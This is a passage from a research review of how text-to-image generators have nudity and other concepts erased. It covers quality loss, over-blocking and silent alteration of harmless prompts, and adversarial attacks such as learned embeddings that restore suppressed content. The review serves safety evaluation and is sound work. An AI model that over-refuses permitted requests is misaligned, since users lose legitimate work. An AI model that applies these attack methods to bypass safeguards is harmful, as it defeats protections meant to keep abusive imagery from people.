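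The attention layers differ too. In a U-Net, the image looks up information in the text through cross-attention. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence where each can draw on all the others. An edit in the wrong place can therefore damage the image directly. Zhou and colleagues erased Snoopy from FLUX in several ways and used FID to measure the change in images of other animals:

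| Vectors changed | FID, dogs | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| Text values | 9.3 | 16.4 |
| Text keys and values | 78.2 | 88.4 |
| Image values | 161.6 | 204.0 |

UCE and MACE rewrite both keys and values in U-Net models. This experiment changed the vectors during sampling and left the weights alone, so it doesn't prove that rewriting both would do the same harm in FLUX. But it suggests that a method found safe on Stable Diffusion 1.4 should be tested again on FLUX.

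Crowding in the text encoder is less likely to be a problem for the methods researchers have tried on FLUX, since these mostly change the image transformer or the sampling. But MACE's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show that a model can get worse at producing the right counts and colours even when its text encoder is unchanged.

### Nudity suppression on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and Switti-AR

Zhou and colleagues also compared nudity suppression across four generators, including Switti-AR, an autoregressive model that builds an image in successive pieces instead of by denoising. Their method, Uni-AdaVD, extends AdaVD to all four by removing the concept from the text's value vectors during sampling. They measured quality on COCO captions with CLIPScore, FID, SSIM and LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. They list no FID for the unmodified models, so they probably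 computed FID against those models' images.

| Generator | Method | Nudity detections | CLIPScore | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 406 | 27.4 | – | – |
| | ESD | 83 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 48.4 |
| | UCE | 56 | 25.9 | 17.6 | 50.4 |
| | Uni-AdaVD | 26 | 26.8 | 17.2 | 60.9 |
| FLUX | None | 460 | 26.8 | – | – |
| | ESD | 375 | 26.1 | 31.1 | 66.5 |
| | UCE | 162 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
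| | Uni-AdaVD | 146 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 73.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 351 | 25.3 | – | – |
| | ESD | 194 | 24.2 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| | UCE | 131 | 24.5 | 43.6 | 61.6 |
| | Uni-AdaVD | 60 | 24.6 | 39.3 | 62.1 |
| Switti-AR | None | 86 | 23.6 | – | – |
| | UCE | 48 | 23.4 | 42.4 | 33.7 |
| | Uni-AdaVD | 31 | 23.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |

All three methods removed a smaller share of the nudity from FLUX than from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD cut nudity detections by four fifths on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but by less than a fifth on FLUX. A small loss of quality on FLUX is therefore less impressive than the same loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

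The quality measures also conflict. CLIPScore and SSIM show that ESD did less harm to FLUX than to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but FID shows more change. On Switti-AR, Uni-AdaVD left CLIPScore almost unchanged, but an SSIM of 36 means that the pictures look very different from the originals. This difference may be harmless, because each piece of a Switti-AR image depends on the earlier ones, and a slight early change can produce a different but equally good picture. The model may also now be drawing the wrong number of objects. None of the four measures can distinguish between these cases.

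### How other work on newer models measures quality

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, found clear collateral loss in similar concepts on two newer designs, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. They erased one celebrity or cartoon character at a time and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check whether others were still recognisable. Their method, GEM, trains FLUX to move its prediction for an unsafe prompt towards its prediction for a safe one and away from the original. After EraseFlow, an earlier method, had erased Angela Merkel from FLUX, Gemini recognised only 17% of the images of three other politicians, compared with 75% after GEM. On Stable Diffusion 3, erasing the character Stitch with EraseFlow left Snoopy recognisable in 13% of images.

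For nudity, Grebe and colleagues report only FID against the base model's own images. On FLUX it was 2.5 for UCE, 4.1 for ESD, 8.2 for GEM and 8.3 for EraseFlow. GEM and EraseFlow also removed the most nudity. Grebe and colleagues warn that FID can miss subtle damage. FID also depends on the prompts and the number of images, which may be why ESD scores 4.1 on FLUX here and 31.1 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

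Other recent papers rely on similar measures. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports how often a classifier recognises the concepts that FLUX should keep, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses an image classifier for objects and CLIP similarity for styles. *GRACE* (2026), which covers SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell as well as older models, uses a general CLIPScore. *EraseAnything++* (2026) tests nudity erasure on FLUX.1 [dev] and measures overall image quality and agreement with the prompt. In their work on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Chatthee and colleagues replaced FID with CMMD because CMMD matches human judgement better and gives more stable results. CMMD still compares whole sets of images, so its score would also stay the same if the images were shuffled among the prompts.

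CLIPScore can detect a severe loss of prompt-following, but smaller changes are harder to interpret. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), the pruning method ConceptPrune erased its targets from Stable Diffusion 3 in 98% of cases, but the average CLIPScore fell from 25.4 to about 15.2. SalUn, which retrains only selected weights, raised the score to 25.8, though erasing concepts seems unlikely to have made the model better at following prompts.

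A larger model can also appear to keep its quality because the edit hardly worked. SDXL's cross-attention key and value matrices hold 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, measured the effect of edits with CLIPScore, CLIP's accuracy at recognising styles, and KID, a metric related to FID. After UCE was used to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, CLIP still recognised his style in 86% of images, and other artists were almost unaffected. Their own method, SPACE, sets most of the entries in these matrices to zero. It reduced recognition of Van Gogh's style to 72%, but also reduced recognition of Picasso's from 100% to 58%.

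No known study has run TIFA or GenEval on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 before and after nudity suppression. Anyone who does so will need to choose the test carefully, because GenEval's detector has trouble judging images from recent systems. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow detailed prompts, GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. The audit didn't cover images that GenEval had passed, some of which may be wrong. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes GenEval2, which has 800 harder prompts, as a response to the detector's trouble with recent systems. The original test is still more suitable for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which fails nearly two thirds of GenEval's counting prompts and resembles the models on which Ghosh and colleagues compared the detector's judgments with people's.

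## Harmless prompts that are blocked or altered

Over-blocking can affect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a first-aid poster or a boxing match, whereas wrong counts and colours can appear in any picture. The system may visibly refuse and return no picture, or it may return a picture but silently leave out or replace part of what the user asked for. Silent changes are harder to notice than refusals and much harder to count.

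### Where refusals and silent changes come from

A commercial image generator is one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the checks around the generator in ChatGPT. The chat model reads the request first and can decline to call the generator. Classifiers then check the prompt and any uploaded picture, and other models inspect the finished image and can withhold it. Any of these checks can cause a refusal, regardless of how the developer trained the generator.

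| Layer | What it can do to a harmless prompt | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Decline to call the generator | Refusal |
| Prompt or upload filter | Stop the request | Refusal |
| Prompt rewriting | Replace sensitive words | Silent change |
| Steering during sampling | Push the image away from listed content | Silent change |
| Changed weights | Draw something else | Silent change |
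| Output filter | Withhold or black out the image | Refusal |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns every prompt into an image and can't refuse one by itself. If a developer has erased nudity from its weights, a request for a Renaissance Venus still produces a picture, perhaps of a clothed woman or of nobody. The black squares that some users see come from a separate safety checker.

Commercial systems also change requests without telling the user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model's "thinking" mode to turn requests that break its rules into safe ones. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of the images in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. This training could also cause the model to alter harmless requests that it mistakes for violations, but the card doesn't measure how often this happens.

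### How OVERT tests for refusals

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the largest public test of over-blocking, measures only refusals. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in nine categories. It counts a missing or fully black image as a refusal, so a silently altered image counts as a success. It also excludes models fine-tuned to forget a concept.

They built the set in four steps:

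1. They took harmless questions from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for testing language models, and had GPT-4o sort them by category.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into image prompts and invented variations. The questions about violence and discrimination rarely provoked refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those two categories.
3. Gemini labelled each prompt harmless or harmful. The researchers deleted the harmful ones and then the near-duplicates.
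4. Chameleon-7B, an open model that handles text and images, answered each prompt eight times. The researchers kept the prompts that it refused often enough.

Because Gemini had both written and checked the prompts, two of the researchers labelled 100 from each category themselves. They agreed with at least 92.6% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category.

For comparison, Gemini rewrote a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts as harmful ones, and 1,785 passed the checks. A prompt for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger became a prompt for a photograph of a crime scene with a body. When the researchers checked 200 of the harmful prompts, they judged 4.5% harmless.

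The test is deliberately difficult because it uses prompts that Chameleon refuses, so the refusal rates it produces don't describe everyday use. The categories are also hard to compare, because a prompt about sexual content qualified if Chameleon refused it once in eight attempts, while one about illegal activities needed eight refusals.

### Refusal rates in five systems

Cheng and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 through its API and on the ChatGPT website. They also tested Google's Imagen 3, FLUX1.1 Pro at its strictest setting, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an optional safety checker. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each refused. The last two rows cover the harmful prompts. A safe response is either a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models judged harmless.

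| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 via API | DALL·E 3 on ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Public information | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
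| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average, harmless** | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| **Harmful prompts refused** | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| **Safe responses to harmful prompts** | 57.5 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 19.5 |

DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of harmless prompts through the API and 51.7% on the website. Both used the same generator, so its training can't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website applies the same filters under stricter rules. ChatGPT's chat model may also have refused some prompts.

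FLUX1.1 Pro relies on a checker that looks at finished images. It blocked 86.5% of the harmless violent prompts but only 3% of the harmless prompts about public information. Blood is visible in an image, but an image doesn't show whether an address or a licence number is private. The checker was little use against real privacy violations, blocking a smaller share of the harmful prompts about individuals (10.0%) than of the harmless ones (14.5%). The checker for Stable Diffusion 3.5 looks mainly for sexual content and let nearly everything through.

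Cheng and colleagues found that systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the DALL·E 3 API refused fewer harmless prompts than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its text filter, which uses a language model and can take context into account.

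Some systems still misjudged context. In the illegal activities category, the DALL·E 3 website refused 74% of harmless prompts but only 67% of harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro also refused harmless prompts more often. One harmless prompt, which asked for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, was refused, while its harmful counterpart, a realistic meeting of smugglers around a map, was not. Prompt selection probably contributed, because Chameleon had refused every harmless prompt in this category eight times, while the harmful prompts were chosen without using Chameleon.

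Some of these refusals may also have been correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated images for nearly all the harmless prompts, and the vision-language models classified 10.8% of those images as harmful. An output filter that withholds such an image is working correctly, even though the prompt was harmless. The classifications could also be wrong, particularly for copyright, where the models flagged 22% of the images.

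### Rewriting a prompt can hide the problem

A system can avoid a refusal by rewording the prompt before it reaches the filters. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini to reword prompts in two categories, then checked by hand whether the new prompts kept their original meaning. The table gives refusal rates before and after rewording.

| Category | Meaning kept | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, web | FLUX1.1 Pro |
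|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

For illegal activities, Imagen 3 and the DALL·E 3 website refused almost none of the rewritten prompts, but more than half of those prompts no longer asked for the same thing, so many visible refusals had become silent changes. Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, generally kept the meaning, while replacing the sensitive words often changed it.

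### Refusal rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's 2025 addendum is one of the few developer documents that report how often a finished product refuses requests it should accept. The company tested ChatGPT's image generator with its filters alone, then with the chat model's refusals added. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted to error rates. The last two rows are parts of the human-written set.

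| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, chat model added | Allowed requests refused, filters only | Allowed requests refused, chat model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
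| Erotic | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |

On the difficult prompts, the chat model increased wrong refusals far more than it reduced unsafe images. For violent, abusive and hateful imagery, unsafe output fell by 3.8 percentage points, while wrong refusals rose by 12.2 points. On the real-world scenarios, which OpenAI chose to resemble actual use, the system refused only 7 in 1,000 allowed requests. The average user will therefore rarely encounter over-blocking, but people who regularly work near the limits of the rules will encounter it often.

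These figures measure errors against OpenAI's own policy. At launch, the company refused any request for an image in the style of a living artist, so those refusals counted as correct even when the picture would have been harmless.

The company's 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how many rule-breaking images the safeguards would have caught, but gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts. In standard mode, the image filter would have caught 87.3% of the rule-breaking images and the prompt filter 77.2%. The image filter would already have caught most of what the prompt filter did, so using both raised the total by only 8.8 points, to 96.1%. Without a count of the harmless prompts that the prompt filter stops, nobody outside the company can weigh them against that gain.

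OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also doesn't measure how often harmless prompts are blocked. It reports that GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two models in the release, showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts designed to break the rules. The system blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and answered 10.4% with a safe image. It blocked 16.3% of violent prompts and answered 83.1% with a safe image. A system that refused every request would have shown no unsafe images, so these figures don't rule out over-blocking.

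### Why harmless words get caught

Filters often react to sensitive words, but the difficulty goes deeper than crude word lists. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, examined where harmful and harmless terms lie in the embedding space of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They used three sets of terms:

- 210 unsafe terms, 30 for each of the seven I2P categories
- 180 general harmless terms, such as "river", "guitar" and "breakfast"
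- 150 harmless terms from fields close to unsafe content, namely combat sports, historical conflict, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery

They trained a linear classifier, which divides the space with a single flat boundary, to separate the unsafe terms from the general harmless ones. On terms not used in training, it flagged 94.5% of the unsafe terms and 3.4% of the general ones. It also flagged 27.0% of the terms from neighbouring fields, about eight times the rate for general terms.

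The classifier had seen no terms from those fields during training, so the 27.0% figure shows that they lie near unsafe terms, but not that a better-trained classifier would confuse them as often. Any classifier that sees only the word will still make some mistakes, because "bleeding" is listed both as an unsafe term, under self-harm, and as a harmless one, under emergency medicine. The unsafe list also includes "autopsy", "depression" and "breasts", which all have ordinary medical uses.

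### Too many directions to remove

Some suppression methods remove a fixed set of unsafe directions from every prompt's embedding. SAFREE, for example, does this without retraining the model. This approach can remove unsafe meaning with little effect on harmless prompts only if that meaning occupies a few directions that harmless prompts barely use.

Park and colleagues estimated the number of directions with the effective rank. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of a set's variation that lie along each of its main directions. The effective rank is

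exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Effective rank is 2 when two directions each hold half of the variation. It is about 1.4 when one holds 90% and the other 10%, because the weaker direction counts for less. In a space of 768 dimensions, each of the seven unsafe categories had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven together had an effective rank of 187.

These numbers depend heavily on list length. Thirty terms can vary in at most 29 directions and 210 terms in at most 209, so both results are close to their maximums, and a list of harmless terms might score just as high. The two figures are also inconsistent. Under the published formula, pooling seven categories that score 22 each could give at most about 160 (7 × 22, plus up to 6 for the differences between the categories' averages). One of the figures probably comes from a slightly different calculation.

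Other tests support the main point better. On a scale where 1 means that two categories occupy the same directions, pairs of unsafe categories overlapped by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. The encoder therefore represents harassment and gore as little more alike than two arbitrary subjects. When the researchers calculated the directions from six unsafe categories, those directions captured the seventh much less well.

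A developer who wants to cover all seven categories must therefore remove many directions, and harmless terms share some of them. The researchers removed increasing numbers of directions and measured how far each term moved and how many of its ten nearest neighbours it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, followed by terms from neighbouring fields and then general terms. This order was similar for T5 and for a larger CLIP encoder that SDXL uses. Removing more directions did more damage to harmless terms.

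This resembles the damage that erasure does to neighbouring concepts, but here it arises in the prompt's embedding before the generator has drawn anything.

### Correcting only the prompts that need it

Park and colleagues' own method, CALM, leaves the model's weights alone and tries to avoid changing harmless prompts at all. It relies on a bank of 210 unsafe terms, each paired with a harmless twin that ChatGPT supplied. "Shooting" goes with "photography", for example, and "riot" with "protest". For each pair, the program calculates

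margin = similarity(prompt, unsafe term) − similarity(prompt, harmless twin)

A prompt with a similarity of 0.62 to "riot" and 0.55 to "protest" has a margin of 0.07. The program then combines the 30 margins m in each category into a score:

0.1 × log(average of exp(m / 0.1))

The score gives the largest margins the most weight but also counts the others. If one margin is 0.1 and the other 29 are −0.1, the score is −0.08. If the largest is 0.4 instead, the score is 0.08. CALM acts on up to three categories with positive scores and otherwise leaves the image unchanged, so one slightly closer unsafe term is not enough to trigger a change.

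When CALM does act, it makes two corrections. It moves each offending token's embedding the shortest distance to the harmless side of a boundary and leaves the other tokens unchanged. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, it also compares the noise predictions for the unsafe terms with those for their twins, and removes the part of the prompt's guidance that points in the unsafe direction.

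The table compares CALM with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ring-A-Bell is a set of adversarial prompts for nudity. FID and CLIPScore are measured on 10,000 images generated from COCO captions.

| Model | Attack success rate, Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.7% | 24.53 | 0.312 |
| SLD | 64.6% | 28.93 | 0.306 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 26.44 | 0.308 |
| UCE | 11.4% | 25.29 | 0.303 |
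| CALM | 7.6% | 24.68 | 0.309 |

CALM removed the most nudity and stayed closest to the base model on both quality measures. It also reduced the average rate of unsafe images across the seven I2P categories from 37.8% to 15.9%. CALM worked about as well with a quarter of the pairs, or with pairs from another language model.

Results on newer generators were weaker. On FLUX.1, the attack success rate fell from 73.4% to 43.0%, and CLIPScore on Ring-A-Bell fell from 0.311 to 0.286, a much larger drop than on COCO captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAFREE did worse on both measures, with an attack success rate of 72.2% and a CLIPScore of 0.261.

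The paper never reports how often CALM alters prompts from medicine, history or combat sports, although such prompts motivated it. In a comparison of embeddings, correcting towards a safe twin disturbed harmless terms less than removing unsafe directions did, and choosing the category for each prompt reduced the disturbance further. Sample images also look faithful, but scores on everyday COCO captions don't measure whether CALM preserves a first-aid illustration. The word pairs give some reason for concern, because "bleeding" is paired with "redness", and if CALM misclassified a prompt about treating a wound, it might draw a rash.

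### Tomatoes and mannequins

Some harmless pictures look like unsafe ones even though their prompts contain no sensitive words. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such scenes in *AEGIS*, including a chef chopping tomatoes, with red pulp and a knife in view, and a mannequin in beige shapewear. They scored the images with CLIPScore. All the results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own method, also called AEGIS, steers a few attention components during sampling.

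| Model | Resembling nudity | Resembling violence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.12 | 33.26 |
| UCE | 33.40 | 31.79 |
| Receler | 31.36 | 31.90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 31.14 | – |
| SAFREE | 32.56 | 30.56 |
| SLD, weak | 32.91 | 33.43 |
| SLD, medium | 32.75 | 31.81 |
| SLD, strong | 32.90 | 30.72 |
| AEGIS | 35.32 | 34.77 |

The three strengths of SLD provide the best-controlled comparison because only the settings differ. On prompts resembling violence, the score fell steadily as the strength rose, as one would expect if stronger steering removed the red pulp or the knife along with the blood. There was no similar decline on prompts resembling nudity.

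There were only five prompts per category, so small differences mean little. AEGIS scored about two points higher than the base model on prompts resembling nudity, which preserving the original images can't explain. Huang and colleagues point out that many of the other methods left these pictures unharmed because they suppress little of this kind of content. A useful test would need hundreds of prompts and would check directly whether the tomatoes and the mannequin are still there.

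### Who bears the cost

The harmless prompts in OVERT suggest which users are likely to be refused. They include requests for images of a school nurse handing out pamphlets on safe sex, ways to cope with an urge to self-harm, and the visiting hours of Buckingham Palace. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2024 report that Google's Gemini refused to draw white people while accepting similar requests for other groups.

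These examples do not measure harm to real users. OVERT's prompts were written by language models. Park and colleagues give one false-positive rate for all five neighbouring fields, so it is unknown whether doctors fare worse than historians. No source here measures how often prompts from working medical illustrators, artists or teachers fail. The best evidence that these groups lose more than others is indirect, and comes from the concentration of wrong refusals among prompts close to the limits of what is allowed.

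OpenAI has loosened some of its rules with such users in mind. Its DALL·E models tried to block every image of a public figure. The 2025 generator allowed images of adult public figures, with limits on violent, hateful and erotic content, and OpenAI cited educational, historical, satirical and political uses as reasons. OpenAI also permitted hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. The filters still block some images that the rules allow, and the rate of wrong refusals for violent, abusive and hateful imagery was 20.5%.

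### When over-blocking may be worth it

A wrong refusal usually costs much less than a seriously harmful image. Suppose a filter estimates a probability p that a request will lead to harm, where H is the cost of showing a harmful image and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p > B / (B + H)

If showing a harmful image is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, a filter should block any request with more than a 1% chance of harm. It is then right to block requests with a 2% chance of harm, even though 98 of every 100 people blocked wanted something harmless.

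Preventing sexual images of children is the clearest justification for such a low threshold. At launch, OpenAI barred edits to photorealistic pictures of children and trained a classifier to recognise them, treating doubtful cases as children. In a test, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. Some young-looking adults presumably couldn't edit their own photographs, which OpenAI accepted for the sake of safety.

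The argument is much weaker where the possible harm is small. The DALL·E 3 website refused 91% of the harmless prompts about public information, although wrongly allowing a picture of a palace's opening hours would hurt nobody. Developers also disagree about what counts as harmless. Cheng and colleagues treat crime in video games as acceptable, but show how to rebuild their test for a company that wants to keep such scenes away from children. Under those rules, many of the refusals they recorded would be correct.

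The calculation also assumes that blocked users know their request was blocked and can rephrase it or try another tool. Someone who receives a silently altered picture may not notice the change. A first-aid poster with a missing wound could mislead everyone who reads it, so B is larger for silent changes than for refusals.

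## Adversarial prompts and the return of suppressed content

An image generator trained to avoid nudity may wrongly block a first-aid poster and still produce nudity for a determined user. Researchers test for this by attacking such models, usually in papers that propose a better safeguard. People cite the results to claim that suppressed content remains recoverable, that suppression makes a model easier to attack, and that a model can resist attacks better only by losing quality. The evidence that content remains recoverable is strong. The evidence for the other two claims depends heavily on the kind of attack and the detector used, and sometimes rests on a few dozen images.

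### Whether suppressed content remains recoverable

Kim and colleagues attacked each erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three ways. UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell use adversarial text. The third attack, the hardest to withstand, adds a learned embedding to the prompt. This embedding is a list of numbers that matches no real word, and the researchers fitted it to each model separately. The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet classified as nude.

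| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 53.4 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 44.6 |
| RECE | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 40.2 |
| MACE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 61.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 65.5 |
| AGE | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| ReCARE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |

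Adversarial text rarely made the erased models produce nudity, but the learned embedding worked on all of them to some degree. ESD's nudity rate rose from 3.2% to 53.4%, almost the base model's rate. ReCARE, the most resistant model, still produced nudity in one image out of nine.

*VisualErase* reports a test that uses no text. With a stricter check than NudeNet, the test recovered nudity from eight erased models about as often as from the base model (39.0% to 47.5% of cases, compared with 42.4%). STEREO and SalUn had the highest rates, although both had blocked nearly all the attacks that used text or embeddings.

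A likely reason suppressed content returns is that many methods mainly change how words influence the image. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the key and value matrices hold only 2.2% of the denoising network's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. An edit there leaves the rest of the network able to draw what it could before. *HOSE* (2026) presents another method of this kind and similarly explains that its edit weakens the influence of the text, but later layers may still rebuild the concept. The method gave only limited protection against one attack aimed at producing nudity.

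Deng and colleagues also audited versions of SDXL with concepts erased. They gave the denoising network a partly finished image containing traces of the erased concept, then measured whether the network completed it. Eight existing methods scored between 0.11 and 0.22 for nudity, where a higher score means more thorough removal. Their own method, AVCE, which also edits layers that don't process text, scored 0.79. AVCE had an advantage because they designed it around this kind of audit. They acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing protocol and three prompt attacks.

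An audit like this measures what the weights still contain, which may be more than a user can extract. A user who must supply traces of an unsafe image already has part of what they want. The learned embedding is better evidence of practical risk because it works with ordinary generation from random noise.

### Whether suppression makes a model easier to attack

Under the learned embedding, MACE and AdvUnlearn produced slightly more nudity than the unmodified model, which, taken literally, means that suppression made the model easier to attack. Kim and colleagues generated five images for each of 88 prompts, 440 in all, so MACE exceeded the base model by only 22 images and AdvUnlearn by 38.

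If the 440 images were independent, chance could easily move the difference between two such rates by about 6.5 percentage points in either direction. MACE's excess of 5.0 points is within that margin, and AdvUnlearn's excess of 8.6 is outside it. But the five images from each prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, the margin would grow to about 9.5 points and include AdvUnlearn's excess too. Both models received the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, so AdvUnlearn's result is borderline.

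A larger problem is that Kim and colleagues report only one learned embedding for each model. Fitting an embedding involves chance, so a second attempt might work better or worse across all 440 images. Reducing that uncertainty requires repeated runs on both the base model and the erased ones, rather than more images.

ReCARE's results give a rough idea of how much the rate can vary. Kim and colleagues trained six other versions with slightly different settings for choosing the protected words. The learned embedding succeeded against these versions in 13.0% to 15.4% of images, compared with 11.1% for the published version. Some of that variation may be a real effect of the settings, but when such small adjustments can change the rate by up to about four points, it is hard to conclude much from MACE's five-point difference.

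*VisualErase* offers weaker support than it first appears to. On its own learned-embedding test, AdvUnlearn produced recognisable nudity in 49.3% of cases and the base model in only 3.5%. But the base model produced nudity in 35.6% of cases with no attack, so the attack evidently failed on that model, and the 3.5% doesn't show how easily someone could misuse it.

A fairer comparison uses each model's worst result across all the tests. In *VisualErase*, that is 70.5% for the base model, 49.3% for AdvUnlearn and 47.5% for STEREO, and none of the erased models exceeds the base model. Yousaf and colleagues tested eight published methods on five sets of unsafe prompts, and no method did worse than the base model on any set. The results of Kim and colleagues therefore support only the conclusion that ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn gave little or no protection against a learned embedding. Nobody has shown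 that these methods made the model more dangerous.

### Why AdvUnlearn looks both strong and weak

AdvUnlearn had the lowest average attack success rate of the methods that Yousaf and colleagues compared (0.4%), but the highest in Kim and colleagues' hardest test (65.5%). The two studies hardly disagree, because they used different attacks. All five of Yousaf and colleagues' test sets consist of text, and AdvUnlearn also did very well on the two text attacks that Kim and colleagues ran, with attack success rates of 1.2% and 0.0%.

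The difference arises because Zhang and colleagues designed AdvUnlearn to withstand small adversarial changes to the prompt, and it changes only the text encoder. The denoising network can therefore still draw nudity if it receives a suitable input, and a learned embedding can provide one that was not part of the encoder's training. *VisualErase* found the same difference, with AdvUnlearn at 0.7% or less on every text attack.

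Adapting the attack to the model doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Yousaf and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack restricted to text. It succeeded in 2.6% to 6.8% of AdvUnlearn's images and 84.5% to 95.5% of the base model's, depending on the classifier.

Kim and colleagues report an odd 23.6% for AdvUnlearn with no attack, which also conflicts with other studies. *VisualErase* reports 0.0%, and Yousaf and colleagues report 1.1% on sexual prompts from I2P. Kim and colleagues may have tested a faulty copy of the model, in which case their 65.5% could be too high as well. Even so, the 49.3% in *VisualErase* suggests that the weakness is real.

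Resistance to text attacks may also depend on the base model, so a good result on Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, may not hold for a later model. On SDXL, Deng and colleagues found that adversarial text succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 66% to 79% of cases and against STEREO in 65% to 77%. Their attacks included Ring-A-Bell, which never succeeded against AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the other three studies. One possible reason is that SDXL reads the prompt with two text encoders, and a method built for a model with one may not work as well.

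Text attacks matter most when a company runs the generator on its own servers and accepts only typed prompts. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also use embeddings, so the harder embedding test is the relevant one for a public model.

### Whether stronger resistance costs quality

Yousaf and colleagues measured attacks and quality on the same models, so their study is the best place to look for a trade-off. Averaged over the five prompt sets, 67.6% of attacks on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded. RECE reduced this to 18.1% and lost 1.5 points on TIFA, which tests whether images match the details of their prompts. MACE reached 7.4% but lost 13.7 points, DES reached 1.0% and lost 4.7, and AdvUnlearn reached 0.4% and lost 13.2.

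The methods that resisted attacks better did not consistently lose more image quality. Across the seven methods in the earlier TIFA comparison, the rank correlation between attack success and TIFA score is only about 0.14, whereas a strict trade-off would give 1. RECE and AdvUnlearn on their own would suggest a trade-off, but MACE lost almost three times as much quality as DES and was easier to attack. Safe-CLIP was worse still, losing 16.2 points while 38.1% of attacks succeeded.

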